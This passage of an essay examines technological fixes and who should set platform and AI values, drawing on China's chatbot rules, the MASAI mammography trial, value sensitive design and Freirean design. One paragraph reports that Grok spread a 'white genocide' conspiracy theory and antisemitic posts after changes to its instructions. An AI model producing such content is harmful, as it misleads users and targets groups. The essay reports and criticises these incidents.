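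China's government doesn't claim to be neutral. Its 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and list national security, the public interest and the healthy development of the technology as their aims. A 2024 technical document added a test. A service must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a set it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those in a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid those subjects. In 2025 the government made these requirements a national standard.

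xAI says that it wants Grok to seek the truth. In May 2025 Grok began raising the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which Musk had helped to popularise. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions and started publishing them. In July Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Nazi messages. xAI apologised and blamed old instructions that an update had brought back into use. By then, outsiders had found a line in the published instructions that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and xAI removed it. Publication helped people to investigate, but it didn't prevent the messages. That September the US government agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each, so the order on neutrality had not kept it out.

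A few sentences of instructions to a popular chatbot can change what millions of people read, which makes it worth taking control of. Mitra and colleagues add that outsiders can't easily protect a model from its owner when they don't know how the company trained it.

But they also reject "false neutrality" and want platforms that side with the oppressed, which a supporter of Trump's order could call capture too. If capture means control by people with the wrong values, each side will see it in the other's work. It seems better to ask whether the people affected can find out the rules, challenge them and use something else. By that standard, the American order is the mildest of these cases, since it is public, American courts and voters can overturn it, and people can still choose other chatbots. China's rules are also public, but they bind every service offered to the public there and leave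 people little room to object. The change to Grok in May was secret until the chatbot's odd answers revealed it.

### What the ability to leave is worth

Supporters of open systems can reply that technical safeguards against corporate control are worth having even though they can be defeated. Twitter shows what can happen without them. Mike Masnick, who sits on Bluesky's board, recounts on Techdirt that Twitter encouraged outside developers in its early years and later shut many of them out under commercial pressure. Nobody could stop this because one company controlled the whole service. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026) argues that users of Bluesky's protocol could respond to a hostile company by moving their data to new hosts and continuing in a copy of the app.

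This is a real advantage, but it depends on preparation. According to fig, people whose host disappears can recover their account if they already have a backup and a key that proves the account is theirs. Many people won't have either. The planned mirror of the network, Hubble, would keep a copy of everyone's public records, but not their images, videos or private data. The company behind Bluesky is funding Hubble's development and first year with a $20,000 grant. It deserves credit for helping users leave its own service, but they shouldn't have to depend on its generosity.

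*Social.Wiki* (Henderson, Klokmose and colleagues, 2026) argues that open protocols make it easier to leave a platform but keep its owner in control, and that people who leave abandon the platform instead of improving it. They may also lose their audience. Bluesky's app averaged 22.1 million monthly users in late 2024 and 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures relayed by Slashdot (*Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months*, 2026). Other services on its protocol are growing, but those figures don't show how many former Bluesky users moved to them.

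Moving to another host also does little against a state that controls users' internet connections. Measurements by OONI (2026), which tracks internet censorship, suggest that most of the Russian networks it tested began blocking Bluesky on 11 April 2026. A user on one of those networks could have switched hosts and still been unable to open the app.

However, the option to leave can deter a company from harming even the users who stay. Suppose 5% of a platform's users have the skill to leave and would do so if the owner started selling everyone's reading habits. If losing them would cost more than the sales would bring in, the owner will probably hold back, and the other 95% will benefit even if they don't know how to leave. This works only when the people who can easily leave object to the same things as those who can't. Those who can easily leave would probably object to having their reading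 habits sold, but they might not notice if moderators stopped removing racist abuse from other people's replies.

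## When technical fixes do work

Peru's laptops did not raise test scores, and judges who saw risk scores made about as many mistakes as judges who didn't. Sætra and Selinger argue that critics make three mistakes when, after enough results like these, they dismiss the next technological fix before anyone has tried it.

A run of failed technical fixes makes another failure more likely, but it doesn't prove, as critics suggest, that the next fix will fail. *The social nature of technology fixes* (Hight and Norbisrath, 2021) describes how the London Ambulance Service began using new dispatch software in October 1992. Emergency calls scrolled off the operators' screens, some dispatches took as long as three hours, and the failure may have contributed to 20 or more deaths. When the service later tried again, the developers asked the dispatchers what they needed and let them try out prototypes,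 and the new system worked.

Critics also overlook reasonable differences in values. Methadone lets heroin users live a fairly normal life without having to find another dose every few hours, but they remain dependent on a drug. Some people think this fails to treat the addiction, while others would gladly accept it, even though both sides may agree on the facts.

Critics of technical fixes underrate how hard it is to change behaviour. A diet very low in carbohydrates can reduce seizures in children whose epilepsy doesn't respond to drugs. Hight and Norbisrath cite research in which 40% to 50% of children gave up the diet within six months because it was too difficult or didn't work well enough. A slightly less effective pill could prevent more seizures overall if more families kept using it.

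These are good arguments against the view that fixes can never bring lasting relief, which Sætra and Selinger find in earlier critics. They are weaker against Selbst and colleagues, who want designers to look at the setting before they build.

Hight and Norbisrath conclude that the concept of a fix is value-neutral, so calling something a fix doesn't tell us whether it is good. They count eyeglasses as a fix, and few people would call eyeglasses a failure. They seem right about the word. Their claim that technology itself is neutral, and that nothing was wrong with the London software as such, is harder to accept. The public inquiry they quote found "fatal flaws" in the design, which assumed that people in an emergency would enter almost perfect data.

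### Three rules for technological fixes

If some fixes work and others don't, it would help to know which are promising before paying for them. In 2008 the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules in the journal *Nature*, which ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises:

1. The technology largely embodies the cause and effect that link the problem to its solution.
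2. People can judge its effects by fairly uncontested criteria.
3. Research can build on a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccination meets all three conditions. The vaccine itself produces the immunity, so it works even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". People can see whether vaccinated children catch the disease, which helps doctors, schools and insurers agree on a policy. Researchers have been improving the same basic tool for more than two centuries, since experimenters guided by folk wisdom developed the first vaccine.

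Reading instruction does badly on all three. A teaching method depends on the people who use it, so results vary with the teacher and the school. Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective over a century. No method has won widespread and lasting acceptance, so researchers have no equivalent of the vaccine to improve.

Sarewitz later warned against expecting much else to work like vaccines, calling them "an exception, not an exemplar" in *The Vaccine Exception*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. A mask's benefit, for example, depends on its material, how people wear it and how close they stand to each other, and scientists are about as unsure of that benefit as they were a century ago.

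Even vaccines have limits. People have opposed them for more than 200 years, according to MIT News' *The long history of vaccine hesitancy*, so clear evidence doesn't guarantee acceptance. Sætra, in *Technology and Sustainable Development*, points out that rich countries were considering third and fourth doses against COVID-19 when the poorest had hardly started vaccinating. Researchers also can't always extend the technical core to another disease. Yaqub (2015) set out to explain why some diseases have vaccines and others, such as HIV, do not.

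The rules also don't always predict what will succeed. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no body of theory or standard technology to build on. Almudi and colleagues would use the rules to screen out unpromising projects. Their formula gives a score of zero to any project that completely fails one rule, so a funder who applied it strictly might have turned Volta down.

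Sarewitz and Nelson think governments can continue research that breaks their rules for technological fixes, but they want its supporters to describe it honestly, as exploratory work that may pay off only in the long term and has a significant chance of failure. Many AI companies would have to change their advertisements to meet this standard.

### AI-supported breast cancer screening

Using AI to help read mammograms comes close to meeting the rules. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although the vast majority show no cancer. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could take over some of this work without more cancers being missed.

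Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each lower-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, either because screening missed them or because they developed afterward.

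Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
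| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces later diagnoses, although ecancer reported a 12% reduction. With so few interval cancers, the results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers wanted to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded. The evidence is much stronger that AI-supported screening finds more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. It also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

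It is unclear whether finding all the additional cancers helped patients. The two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 76 more at screening in the AI group and only 11 fewer over the next two years. Doctors might have found many of the other 65 later anyway. Some might never have harmed anyone, in which case finding them led only to worry and needless treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening round should help settle this, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group if AI simply found them earlier.

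MASAI fits the three rules well. Software that spots a tumour provides much of the link between the problem and its solution, though doctors still have to treat the patient. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and nearly everyone wants fewer late diagnoses. Mammograms are standard enough for researchers to keep building on them. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a newer trial in which AI picked out women who had clear mammograms but a high risk of cancer. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't.

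The trial also tested the software and the radiologists together, so its results include any effect of radiologists trusting the software too much. And the software reduced the shortage of radiologists' time, whereas a therapy chatbot leaves the number of therapists unchanged.

### What other health systems still need to find out

MASAI took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity. Another health system would therefore need to test the software with its own machines, staff and patients, and keep monitoring the results after adopting it. It would also want a cost analysis, which the Swedish researchers have not yet done.

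How much work AI saves radiologists depends on how a country screens now. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in MASAI's AI group were each read by only one radiologist. Two radiologists read each of the rest, so every 100 mammograms took about 110 readings, 45% fewer than the 200 needed when two radiologists read every mammogram. In a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the same rule would raise the total from 100 to 110.

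Such a country might still want AI because it finds more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which one radiologist read each mammogram. AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without significantly changing the number called back. Studies in Denmark and Germany also found about one more cancer per 1,000 women, though neither randomised its participants. But the gains depend on the tool and on how a programme uses it, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

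Clinics that use three-dimensional mammography have less evidence to rely on. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 such examinations. The researchers in that study estimated that AI could reduce readings by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. However, they ran the software on old images, so no radiologist acted on its advice.

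England is running its own trial, EDITH. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun and that the health service will invite nearly 700,000 women. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), the trial will take three years and cost £10 million. That is a lot to spend on checking a tool that has already done well in Sweden, but it is only about half of what the Dutch government spent on the Coronamelder.

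### Other AI features under the same rules

Other AI features do worse than MASAI under Sarewitz and Nelson's rules. The verdicts below cover three of these features, which Sarewitz and Nelson did not assess themselves.

| | Embodies cause and effect | Fairly uncontested criteria | Standard core to build on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-supported screening | Mostly: finds tumours, but doctors treat them | Mostly: some doubt over harmless cancers | Yes: mammograms and image software |
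| Content filter | Partly: removes messages, not hostility | No: groups disagree about harm | Partly: labels differ by language and culture |
| Risk score | No: predicts, but a judge decides | No: fairness measures conflict | Partly: depends on flawed arrest records |
| Companion chatbot | Partly: offers conversation, not human company | Partly: feeling less lonely may not mean being less isolated | Partly: models improve, but not clearly as companions |

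Better engineering can't resolve disagreement about what counts as success. Language models have improved enormously, and filters and chatbots improve with them, but a better model still can't settle whether a rude comment about the Catholic Church is harmful.

A tool can also do well on one problem and badly on another. A spam filter is a kind of content filter, but people mostly agree about what spam is, and they can check for mistakes in their spam folder. A court could use a risk score to decide which defendants should get a reminder of their court date. The court could judge the score by counting missed appearances, and a false alarm would mean one unnecessary text message.

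### Danaher's modest techno-optimism

Some people expect much more from technology than better screening. Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* defines the term as the view that good outweighs bad, now or in the future, and that technology is an important reason why. Königs explains that, on this view, technology makes the world good as well as better. In the strongest version, good is certain to outweigh bad by a wide margin, and technology is enough to bring this about. Danaher rejects that version because nobody can predict technology far ahead and people can use the same invention for good or ill.

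Danaher defends a more modest version of techno-optimism. He argues that it is at least possible that technology will help the good to prevail, and that whether it does depends partly on what people do together. People are more likely to make the effort if they believe they can succeed, but they also need institutions that produce ideas, select the best ones and turn them into working technology. Danaher admits that existing institutions are not very good at selecting, because markets favour what is profitable and democracies favour what is popular, and neither is always good for people in the long run.

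The claim about belief is the weakest part of this defence. Danaher cites studies in which people who were optimistic about their health or relationships tended to do better, but a government is not much like an individual patient. The Dutch health ministry was very confident in its app, and that confidence may have contributed to the problems.

The rest fits with the weak critique, because Danaher agrees that technology is not enough by itself. MASAI had the kind of institutional support he has in mind. Swedish charities and public bodies paid for the trial, and a public screening programme was willing to compare the new method with the old one before adopting it.

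### Whether the critique proves too much

Defenders of technical fixes can object that the same reasoning would condemn laws and social programmes that the critics want to keep, since these also fail outside their first setting. A tutoring scheme that works in a town full of retired teachers may do nothing in a town without any. An American privacy law led parents to help their children lie about their age, and Kentucky's law on risk assessments lost more than half of its early effect within a few years. Sætra and Selinger stress that non-technical remedies have drawbacks too, and mention that some writers already discuss "legislative solutionism" and "economic solutionism".

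Sarewitz and Nelson strengthen the objection. They argue that it is much harder to improve results when people have to apply knowledge through training, incentives or public policy than when a technology contains most of it. If so, a social programme should usually be harder to transfer than a vaccine.

Critics can reply that people can at least contest laws and social programmes through public institutions. Voters can replace legislators, courts can strike down laws, and families can appeal when an office refuses them a benefit. When a company's filter deletes someone's message, that person often can't even find out what threshold the company chose.

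That difference is important, but it comes from who controls the remedy, and a technical remedy can be under public control. EDITH belongs to a public health service that answers to Parliament. China's rules for chatbots are laws, but people there have little room to object to them. Being able to contest a remedy also doesn't make it work. Parents, teachers and politicians have argued in public about reading lessons for generations, with little improvement by Sarewitz and Nelson's account.

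The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who prefers laws to technical fixes just because fixes fail in new settings. It doesn't support the claim that a feature can be universally safe or emancipatory, because a tutoring scheme's failure in one town is no evidence that a filter will work in every country. A university choosing between a chatbot and another counsellor should ask for evidence from similar universities for both options, and whether students will have any way to change the decision if it turns out badly.

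## The argument for setting platform values collectively and in context

Critics of technosolutionism think the people affected by a platform should help set its values. These values are the priorities that the platform's rules and design put into effect, such as safety, free expression or privacy, and how it ranks them. Similarly, a university that lets students overturn its choice of chatbot accepts that the choice is partly theirs.

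The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers put a ranking of values into effect when they choose a platform's features.
2. Reasonable people rank those values differently.
3. The right ranking depends partly on local facts and norms.
4. People who are subject to a ranking have a claim to help set it.
5. So designers should not fix the ranking alone.

Research on design, disagreement and context can support the first three premises. The fourth is a moral claim, and the argument fails without it.

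### How design choices rank values

A designer can rank values without mentioning any. Suppose a stricter filter would remove another 100 threats a month, along with another 400 harmless posts. A company that adopts it is treating the removal of one threat as worth the loss of at least four harmless posts, while a company that rejects it is treating that loss as too great. Running no filter is also a choice, because the company accepts every threat in order to keep every harmless post.

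In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) argued that the design of a machine or a road can settle a political question before anyone uses it. His famous example is some 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. According to Winner, Robert Moses, the official who built them, made them too low for buses. Poor and Black people, who mostly relied on public transport, would have trouble reaching the public park at Jones Beach as a result.

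The example of Moses's bridges is probably wrong. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced the story to two interviews in a biography of Moses. He found that American parkways barred buses, with apparently one exception, and that people could reach Long Island's beaches by other roads. If so, the rule would have kept buses out even if the bridges had been higher.

Winner's less famous examples are more convincing. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. The machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it, and plant breeders developed tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could withstand it. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Other changes in farming may explain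 part of the decline.

Nobody seems to have planned this result. Winner makes the same point about the buses, pavements and buildings that shut disabled Americans out of public life until they organised in the 1970s. He blames long neglect more than malice, but a designer who never thinks about wheelchair users still gives their access the lowest priority.

Software is easier to change than a bridge, so a bad ranking need not last as long. But a company can also change its ranking overnight without telling anyone.

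### How far people disagree about safety

Companies that promise safety can mean nearly opposite things by it. ZeMKI's *New publication by Paloma Viejo Otero and Rebecca Scharlach* (2025), a notice from a research centre in Bremen, describes a study of eight "Alt Tech" platforms, including Gab, Parler and Truth Social, which people often associate with the far right. These platforms advocate unrestricted expression, describe safety measures as censorship and promote the ideal of a digitally mature user.

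*How Alt-Tech Platforms Position Themselves on User Safety* (Bruns, 2024) contains notes from a talk on the same study. The researchers read the platforms' guidelines and mission statements and looked at where each company placed them on its site. They found that the companies stressed users' freedom, played down their own responsibility and left users to protect themselves. Facebook had moved the other way in 2019, when it replaced its emphasis on the free flow of information with one on safety.

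Policy documents show how companies present themselves, which may differ from what their users want. Mainstream companies also have their own reasons for defining safety as they do. The Berkman Klein Center's *Safety for Whom?* (2023) quotes research by Zahra Stardust and collaborators, who argue that platforms pick out safety concerns in response to controversies and media panics, then propose solutions that justify more automated surveillance and identity checks.

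People who moderate content disagree about fewer things than the companies do, but they doubt that any single set of rules could suit everyone. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran six online workshops in the summer of 2022 with 33 people from technology companies, universities and non-profits, who had a combined 230 years of experience. Participants listed the obstacles to moderating well, mapped how moderation currently works, and then redrew the map as if there were no limits on money or technology.

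The participants agreed that good moderation is principled, consistent, contextual, proactive, transparent and accountable, and that platforms have to commit to particular values because neutrality is impossible. One participant, a journalist, said, "There is no global set of values." A second described a word for women that is unacceptable in the United States and ordinary in Australia. Removing it everywhere imposes an American norm, but keeping it leaves up a word that many people find misogynistic. Another participant had worked with a large dataset in which about a third of annotators disagreed even about the posts rated "toxic".

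One product manager at Meta pointed out that consistency conflicts with attention to context. A rule that moderators can apply the same way everywhere has to ignore much of what makes each case different, and more money would not change that.

Blackwell, who has worked for Meta and Twitter, first approached people she knew, because they could lose their jobs for speaking openly. Most were Western, white and highly educated, and they included few of the outsourced moderators in poorer countries who do most of the daily work. The participants therefore know a good deal about how staff at headquarters write the rules, but less about what rules people in Penang would write for themselves.

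People can reasonably disagree about a swear word or a rude comment about a church. But one participant asked whether a platform should listen to users who think child sexual abuse material is acceptable. It plainly shouldn't, so someone has to decide which disagreements count as reasonable.

### What depends on context

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains how one value, privacy, depends on context. Under her theory of "contextual integrity", information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Those norms cover who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

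For example, if a patient tells her doctor about her depression, the doctor can tell a specialist who is treating her but not her employer, although the information is the same. A single "private" setting can't capture that difference. One rule for all chatbots couldn't either, since a person might expect a hospital's chatbot to alert a nurse but be horrified if a companion chatbot did.

Circumstances vary between places, as norms do. An app that shows roughly where its users live may be a nuisance in one country and help the police arrest gay people in another. A designer can allow for this and still believe that everyone has the same right to safety. The premise about context therefore rules out using the same settings worldwide, but it is compatible with values that hold everywhere.

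Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington began developing in the 1990s, is meant to get engineers to think about values before they build. Designers work out which values are at stake and examine how particular features help or hinder them. They consult direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. If a block of flats has security cameras, the guards are direct stakeholders, and the residents and visitors are indirect ones. Residents may want protection from burglars and still resent being filmed.

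The method also has a rule of thumb for conflicts. A feature that many people want is a "value flow", and one that even a few people strongly oppose is a "value dam", because their resistance may be enough to stop the system from working. The rule gives a minority with strong objections more weight than a simple vote would.

*Value Sensitive Design*, an early statement of the approach, concerns systems that support "enduring human values", such as privacy, autonomy and freedom from bias. In 2012 Alan Borning and Michael Muller argued that the approach claimed too much. Borning had helped write its main overview. The two wanted practitioners to soften their position on universal values, say where their lists of values came from, give participants a stronger voice in publications, and be more open about the researchers' own voice. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) listed power and cultural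 sensitivity among the candidate challenges for the field.

Power is the harder of those two problems. The designer usually runs the study and decides who counts as a stakeholder and what to do with the answers. Even after residents explain why they object to a camera outside their door, the designer can still install it.

### Why disagreement alone does not require collective choice

A company could accept everything so far, hire anthropologists in every country, survey its users and write a sensible local ranking for each place, yet still make the decisions alone. The case against doing so depends on a premise about legitimacy, that good judgement about a rule doesn't by itself give anyone the right to impose it. For example, a nutritionist may know better than a family what the family should eat, but that doesn't give the nutritionist the right to control their meals.

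Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling apply a version of this premise to AI. In their view, developers need to be able to justify an AI system to the people it affects, who hold different values. Training a system to follow its user's intentions, or to be "helpful, honest and harmless", doesn't meet that standard. Such goals leave too many cases open, particularly when a system affects several people at once, and someone who doesn't share the developer's values has no particular reason to accept them. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles chosen through a fair process instead.

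Großmann is right that people would first have to agree on what makes a process fair, but they often agree on that more readily than on results. Most voters whose candidate loses an election accept that the winner may govern, even if they still oppose the winner's policies.

Some of the moderation professionals said much the same. One told Blackwell that people don't need to agree with every decision, but they have to respect how the company made it. Another said that a policy needn't be popular and just has to be something "people can't really push back on". That is a much lower standard, which a company could meet with polite explanations and an appeals form while keeping all the power. Users are easier to govern when they feel that a process is fair, even if it isn't.

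Users also have a stronger claim to take part in setting a platform's values when the platform is hard to replace or leave. A member who dislikes the rules of a knitting forum run by 200 people can start another, but hardly anyone can start an alternative to a search engine that most of a country uses. Leaving is often difficult even when there are alternatives. Dym, Pasupuleti and Fiesler (2022), in *Building a Pillowfort*, recall that when Reddit banned several forums in 2015, some users moved to a rival site, but Reddit lost little activity.

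Dym and colleagues studied Pillowfort, a small blogging platform designed for fans who write stories and draw pictures about existing characters. Many of these fans had left Tumblr after it banned adult content in December 2018. Over two years, Pillowfort's staff announced proposed changes in public posts and discussed them with users. The study found that political forces outside the site, such as federal regulation, could override the values that staff and users had negotiated. This isn't necessarily a failure of collective choice, because a democratic legislature also represents people, including those who never joined the platform but whose photographs appear on it.

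Collective choice is also not always necessary for a good result. McRae (2025) studied the effects of Google's app store tightening its rules on violent threats and misinformation in 2022. It compared three Alt Tech platforms with different exposure to the change, using more than 28 million posts from 62,000 users. Threats fell sharply and stayed down on the exposed platforms, especially among high-risk users, even though none of those users had voted for the rule. However, lawful posts on politically sensitive subjects also fell, and Google had in effect decided for other companies' users that this loss was acceptable.

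Many arrangements would satisfy the conclusion that designers should not decide alone. The law professor Monteiro (2026) proposes one called "platform federalism", though not as a panacea. User communities would have primary authority, and the company would keep a fixed list of powers, including the power to act against specified kinds of wrongdoing by a community. The communities and the company would settle the boundary between their powers through collective bargaining. The law could protect a company from liability for users' posts only if it set up such a structure.

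### Freirean design

Mitra and colleagues want a more radical change, in which communities build platforms for themselves. They take the idea from Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator whose *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* first appeared in 1968. Freire criticised what he called the banking model of education, in which teachers deposit knowledge and students memorise and repeat it. He preferred "problem-posing" education, in which teachers and students discuss the students' own situation, work out together what oppresses them, and act to change it.

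Freire thought that well-meaning leaders, like bad teachers, could treat people as objects. Leaders do this when they try to free people without involving them, as if carrying objects out of a burning building. He argued that people's conviction that they must fight for their freedom has to come from their own growing awareness of their oppression, and is "not a gift bestowed by the revolutionary leadership".

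Mitra and colleagues see the same relationship between technologists and users. In their account, the two groups differ in power because a technologist can change the system, while a user has to ask for changes. They reject the idea that technologists liberate marginalised people by inventing better safeguards to protect them from harm. They include themselves in this criticism because they used to do conventional research on fairness and transparency.

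They also think that earlier methods for involving users left too much power with technologists.

| Approach | When users can change the system | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Participatory design | Usually until the design is finished | Technologists |
| Metadesign | Throughout the system's life | Mostly technologists |
| Freirean design | Throughout the system's life | Communities |

Metadesign, which comes closest to Freirean design, contributes the idea of underdesign, in which designers deliberately leave parts of a system unfinished for other people to complete. In Freirean design, a community could build its own search tools, moderation service or way of presenting information. One group might create a guide to queer Dalit history (Dalits are people at the bottom of the Indian caste system). Another group could combine the guide with its own material without asking first,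 and the original group could withdraw the guide from a combination it disliked.

Technologists would still be needed to explain the risks of new technologies to the people most exposed to them, and to build the shared system that communities extend. They would also pay communities, so that the platform doesn't depend on the unpaid labour of people who are already poor. Mitra and colleagues set out eight problems for the shared system, including how to govern it democratically, fund it, and keep governments from blocking it.

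They acknowledge several difficulties. Involving many communities may slow development, and they can only speculate that loose coordination would help. People who moved from Twitter to Mastodon in 2022 struggled even to choose a server, so a platform that asks its users to build things could easily overwhelm them. The system needs ways to remove child sexual abuse material quickly, but these could also be used for censorship. A platform that sides with the oppressed may eventually have to choose between its principles and the law.

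Freirean design is still a proposal, and no working platform uses it. It answers the objection to value sensitive design because residents who control the cameras don't need to persuade a designer. But it is unclear whether enough residents would want to control them.

### Human rights as a common minimum

One reply is that most countries have already agreed on some values by ratifying the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free expression and privacy. The covenant lets states restrict expression only by law and only where necessary for listed purposes, such as protecting other people's rights. In 2018 David Kaye, then the United Nations' expert on free expression, urged platforms to base their rules on human rights law. Companies' safety teams have a reason to put safety first, and considering rights could balance that priority.

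Rights settle only part of the ranking, which leaves the rest to be chosen collectively. Germany punishes Holocaust denial and the United States doesn't, though both governments say they respect free expression. A rights standard would probably forbid a state from jailing someone for a rude remark about the Catholic Church, but it doesn't determine whether a parenting forum should leave the remark up.

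Susan Benesch, who ran the Dangerous Speech Project at the time of Blackwell's workshops, suggested keeping universal definitions, as in international law, but moderating differently by culture. She acknowledged that users sometimes have terrible ideas, and that overruling them means educated people from a few countries impose their views on everyone else.

The human-rights objection therefore does not defeat the argument, but it means that communities should choose platform values within limits that no vote can remove. The Covenant also gives citizens a right to take part in public affairs. Whether running a search engine counts as a public affair is debatable, but the case gets stronger as a platform becomes harder to avoid.

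### Majorities that oppress

Such limits are most clearly needed when a community wants to hurt someone. Suppose 900 of a forum's 1,000 members vote to publish the home addresses of people they dislike. The vote may be democratic among the members, but most of the people whose addresses would be published probably aren't members and so had no vote.

Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, is an example of the general problem. Van Schenck (2026), in *Replatformization and the expansion of the alt-tech ecosystem on kiwi farms*, describes how platforms like it claim to be unregulated while adopting governance tactics to survive attempts to remove them from the internet. This is similar in form to what supporters of decentralised platforms hope for, because a community that larger services have shut out is building infrastructure that those services can't take away.

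If, as the premise about legitimacy holds, people who are subject to a platform's decisions have a claim to help set them, that includes the people its users harass. Anyone who limits this claim to members cannot adequately explain what is wrong with Kiwi Farms. Monteiro's scheme would let the larger platform enforce rules against such a community, but only while the community depends on the platform.

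Mitra and colleagues accept that oppressors can use an open platform too, so they argue that communities must take part within a democratic framework committed to emancipation. This is sensible, but somebody has to write the framework and decide when a community has broken its rules.

### What experts are for

Many decisions about a platform need technical knowledge. Without it, users could vote for a filter that catches every threat and never removes a joke, which nobody can build. Gerhard Fischer, one of metadesign's main advocates, wrote that ordinary users generally won't build tools as good as a professional's, because they care more about their work than about the tool.

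This objection is strong against asking everyone to write software but much weaker against letting them set priorities. Patients can decide whether to have an operation without knowing how to perform one. Their surgeon has to explain what it can achieve and what might go wrong, and engineers could do the same for a filter. In practice, the two roles are harder to separate, because an engineer who presents only two options has already made much of the decision.

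People can also acquire expertise when they have a reason to. Dym and colleagues point to Archive of Our Own, a large site for fan fiction. Members of the community, mostly women, built it, and many learned to code in the process. Volunteers still maintain the tagging system that makes its stories searchable.

Pillowfort had a harder time. It grew from about 10,000 users to more than 100,000 by May 2021, but when it tried to open to the public in January 2021, serious security flaws took it offline for several months. Staff and users had good conversations about what the site should value, but the site also needed someone who could find the flaws beforehand.

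### Universal aims without universal means

If the right ranking of values varies from place to place, perhaps nothing is right or wrong beyond local opinion. *Designing for Whom?* (Hamm, 2025) comes close to accepting this view. It argues that what people know, desire or consider good is never universal, and that "the human" in technology ethics usually means a rational, propertied white man. Hamm wants designers to give up the fantasy of neutral norms and help communities design from within their own worlds.

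Hamm is right that designers often assume they represent all of humanity. But if no norm applies across different worlds, that includes the norm that powerful people should listen to marginalised ones. A government that censors its chatbots could reply that inclusion is a Western value and that it is designing from its own world. To say that the government is wrong, critics need at least one standard that applies to it whether or not it agrees.

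The argument for collective choice also depends on a universal standard, because its premise about legitimacy is meant to apply everywhere. Denying all universal norms would mean rejecting that premise, and the conclusion would no longer follow.

Mitra and colleagues want "universal humanization" and an end to every structural form of oppression, including racism, patriarchy, casteism and ableism. But they deny that any one design will achieve this in all of American inner cities, the favelas of Rio and the bastis, or slums, of Kolkata. These positions are consistent because the same goal can require different designs in different places.

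The position is harder to defend when a community disagrees with its aim. Suppose a village in which women and lower-caste people have had a full say still decides that its search service should hide information about divorce. Someone then has to judge whether this is an emancipatory choice or a sign that oppression has shaped what people ask for. Mitra and colleagues recommend relying on critical scholarship to tell the difference. But if scholars can overrule the village, they take on the role of liberator that Mitra and colleagues reject. If they can't, nothing guarantees that the platform will serve emancipation.

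Mitra and colleagues also say that technology cannot truly be emancipatory unless communities take part in making it, which looks like a universal claim about means. This is consistent with their rejection of design tricks, because participation can be necessary everywhere without being sufficient. But the claim needs evidence, and one of their own examples fits it poorly. They praise the messaging app Signal for helping people get around government blocks, yet a small central organisation designs Signal, and most of the dissidents who rely on it have never changed its code.

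They could reply that Signal protects people without emancipating them, since Freire's idea of freedom includes taking part in one's own liberation. But that makes the claim true by definition, and the distinction may matter little to a dissident who has stayed out of prison. A safer claim is that participation usually makes a platform more likely to serve the people it affects, and that designers who leave them out should have to explain why. That position is stable when combined with a short list of rights that no community can vote away, although it gives up some of Freire's ambition. Outsiders would still sometimes overrule a community, but only to enforce limits they had published in advance and that apply equally to everyone. The village could then keep its search service but could not hide the law on divorce from women who might need it.

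## How the public has been given a say in AI values, and with what results

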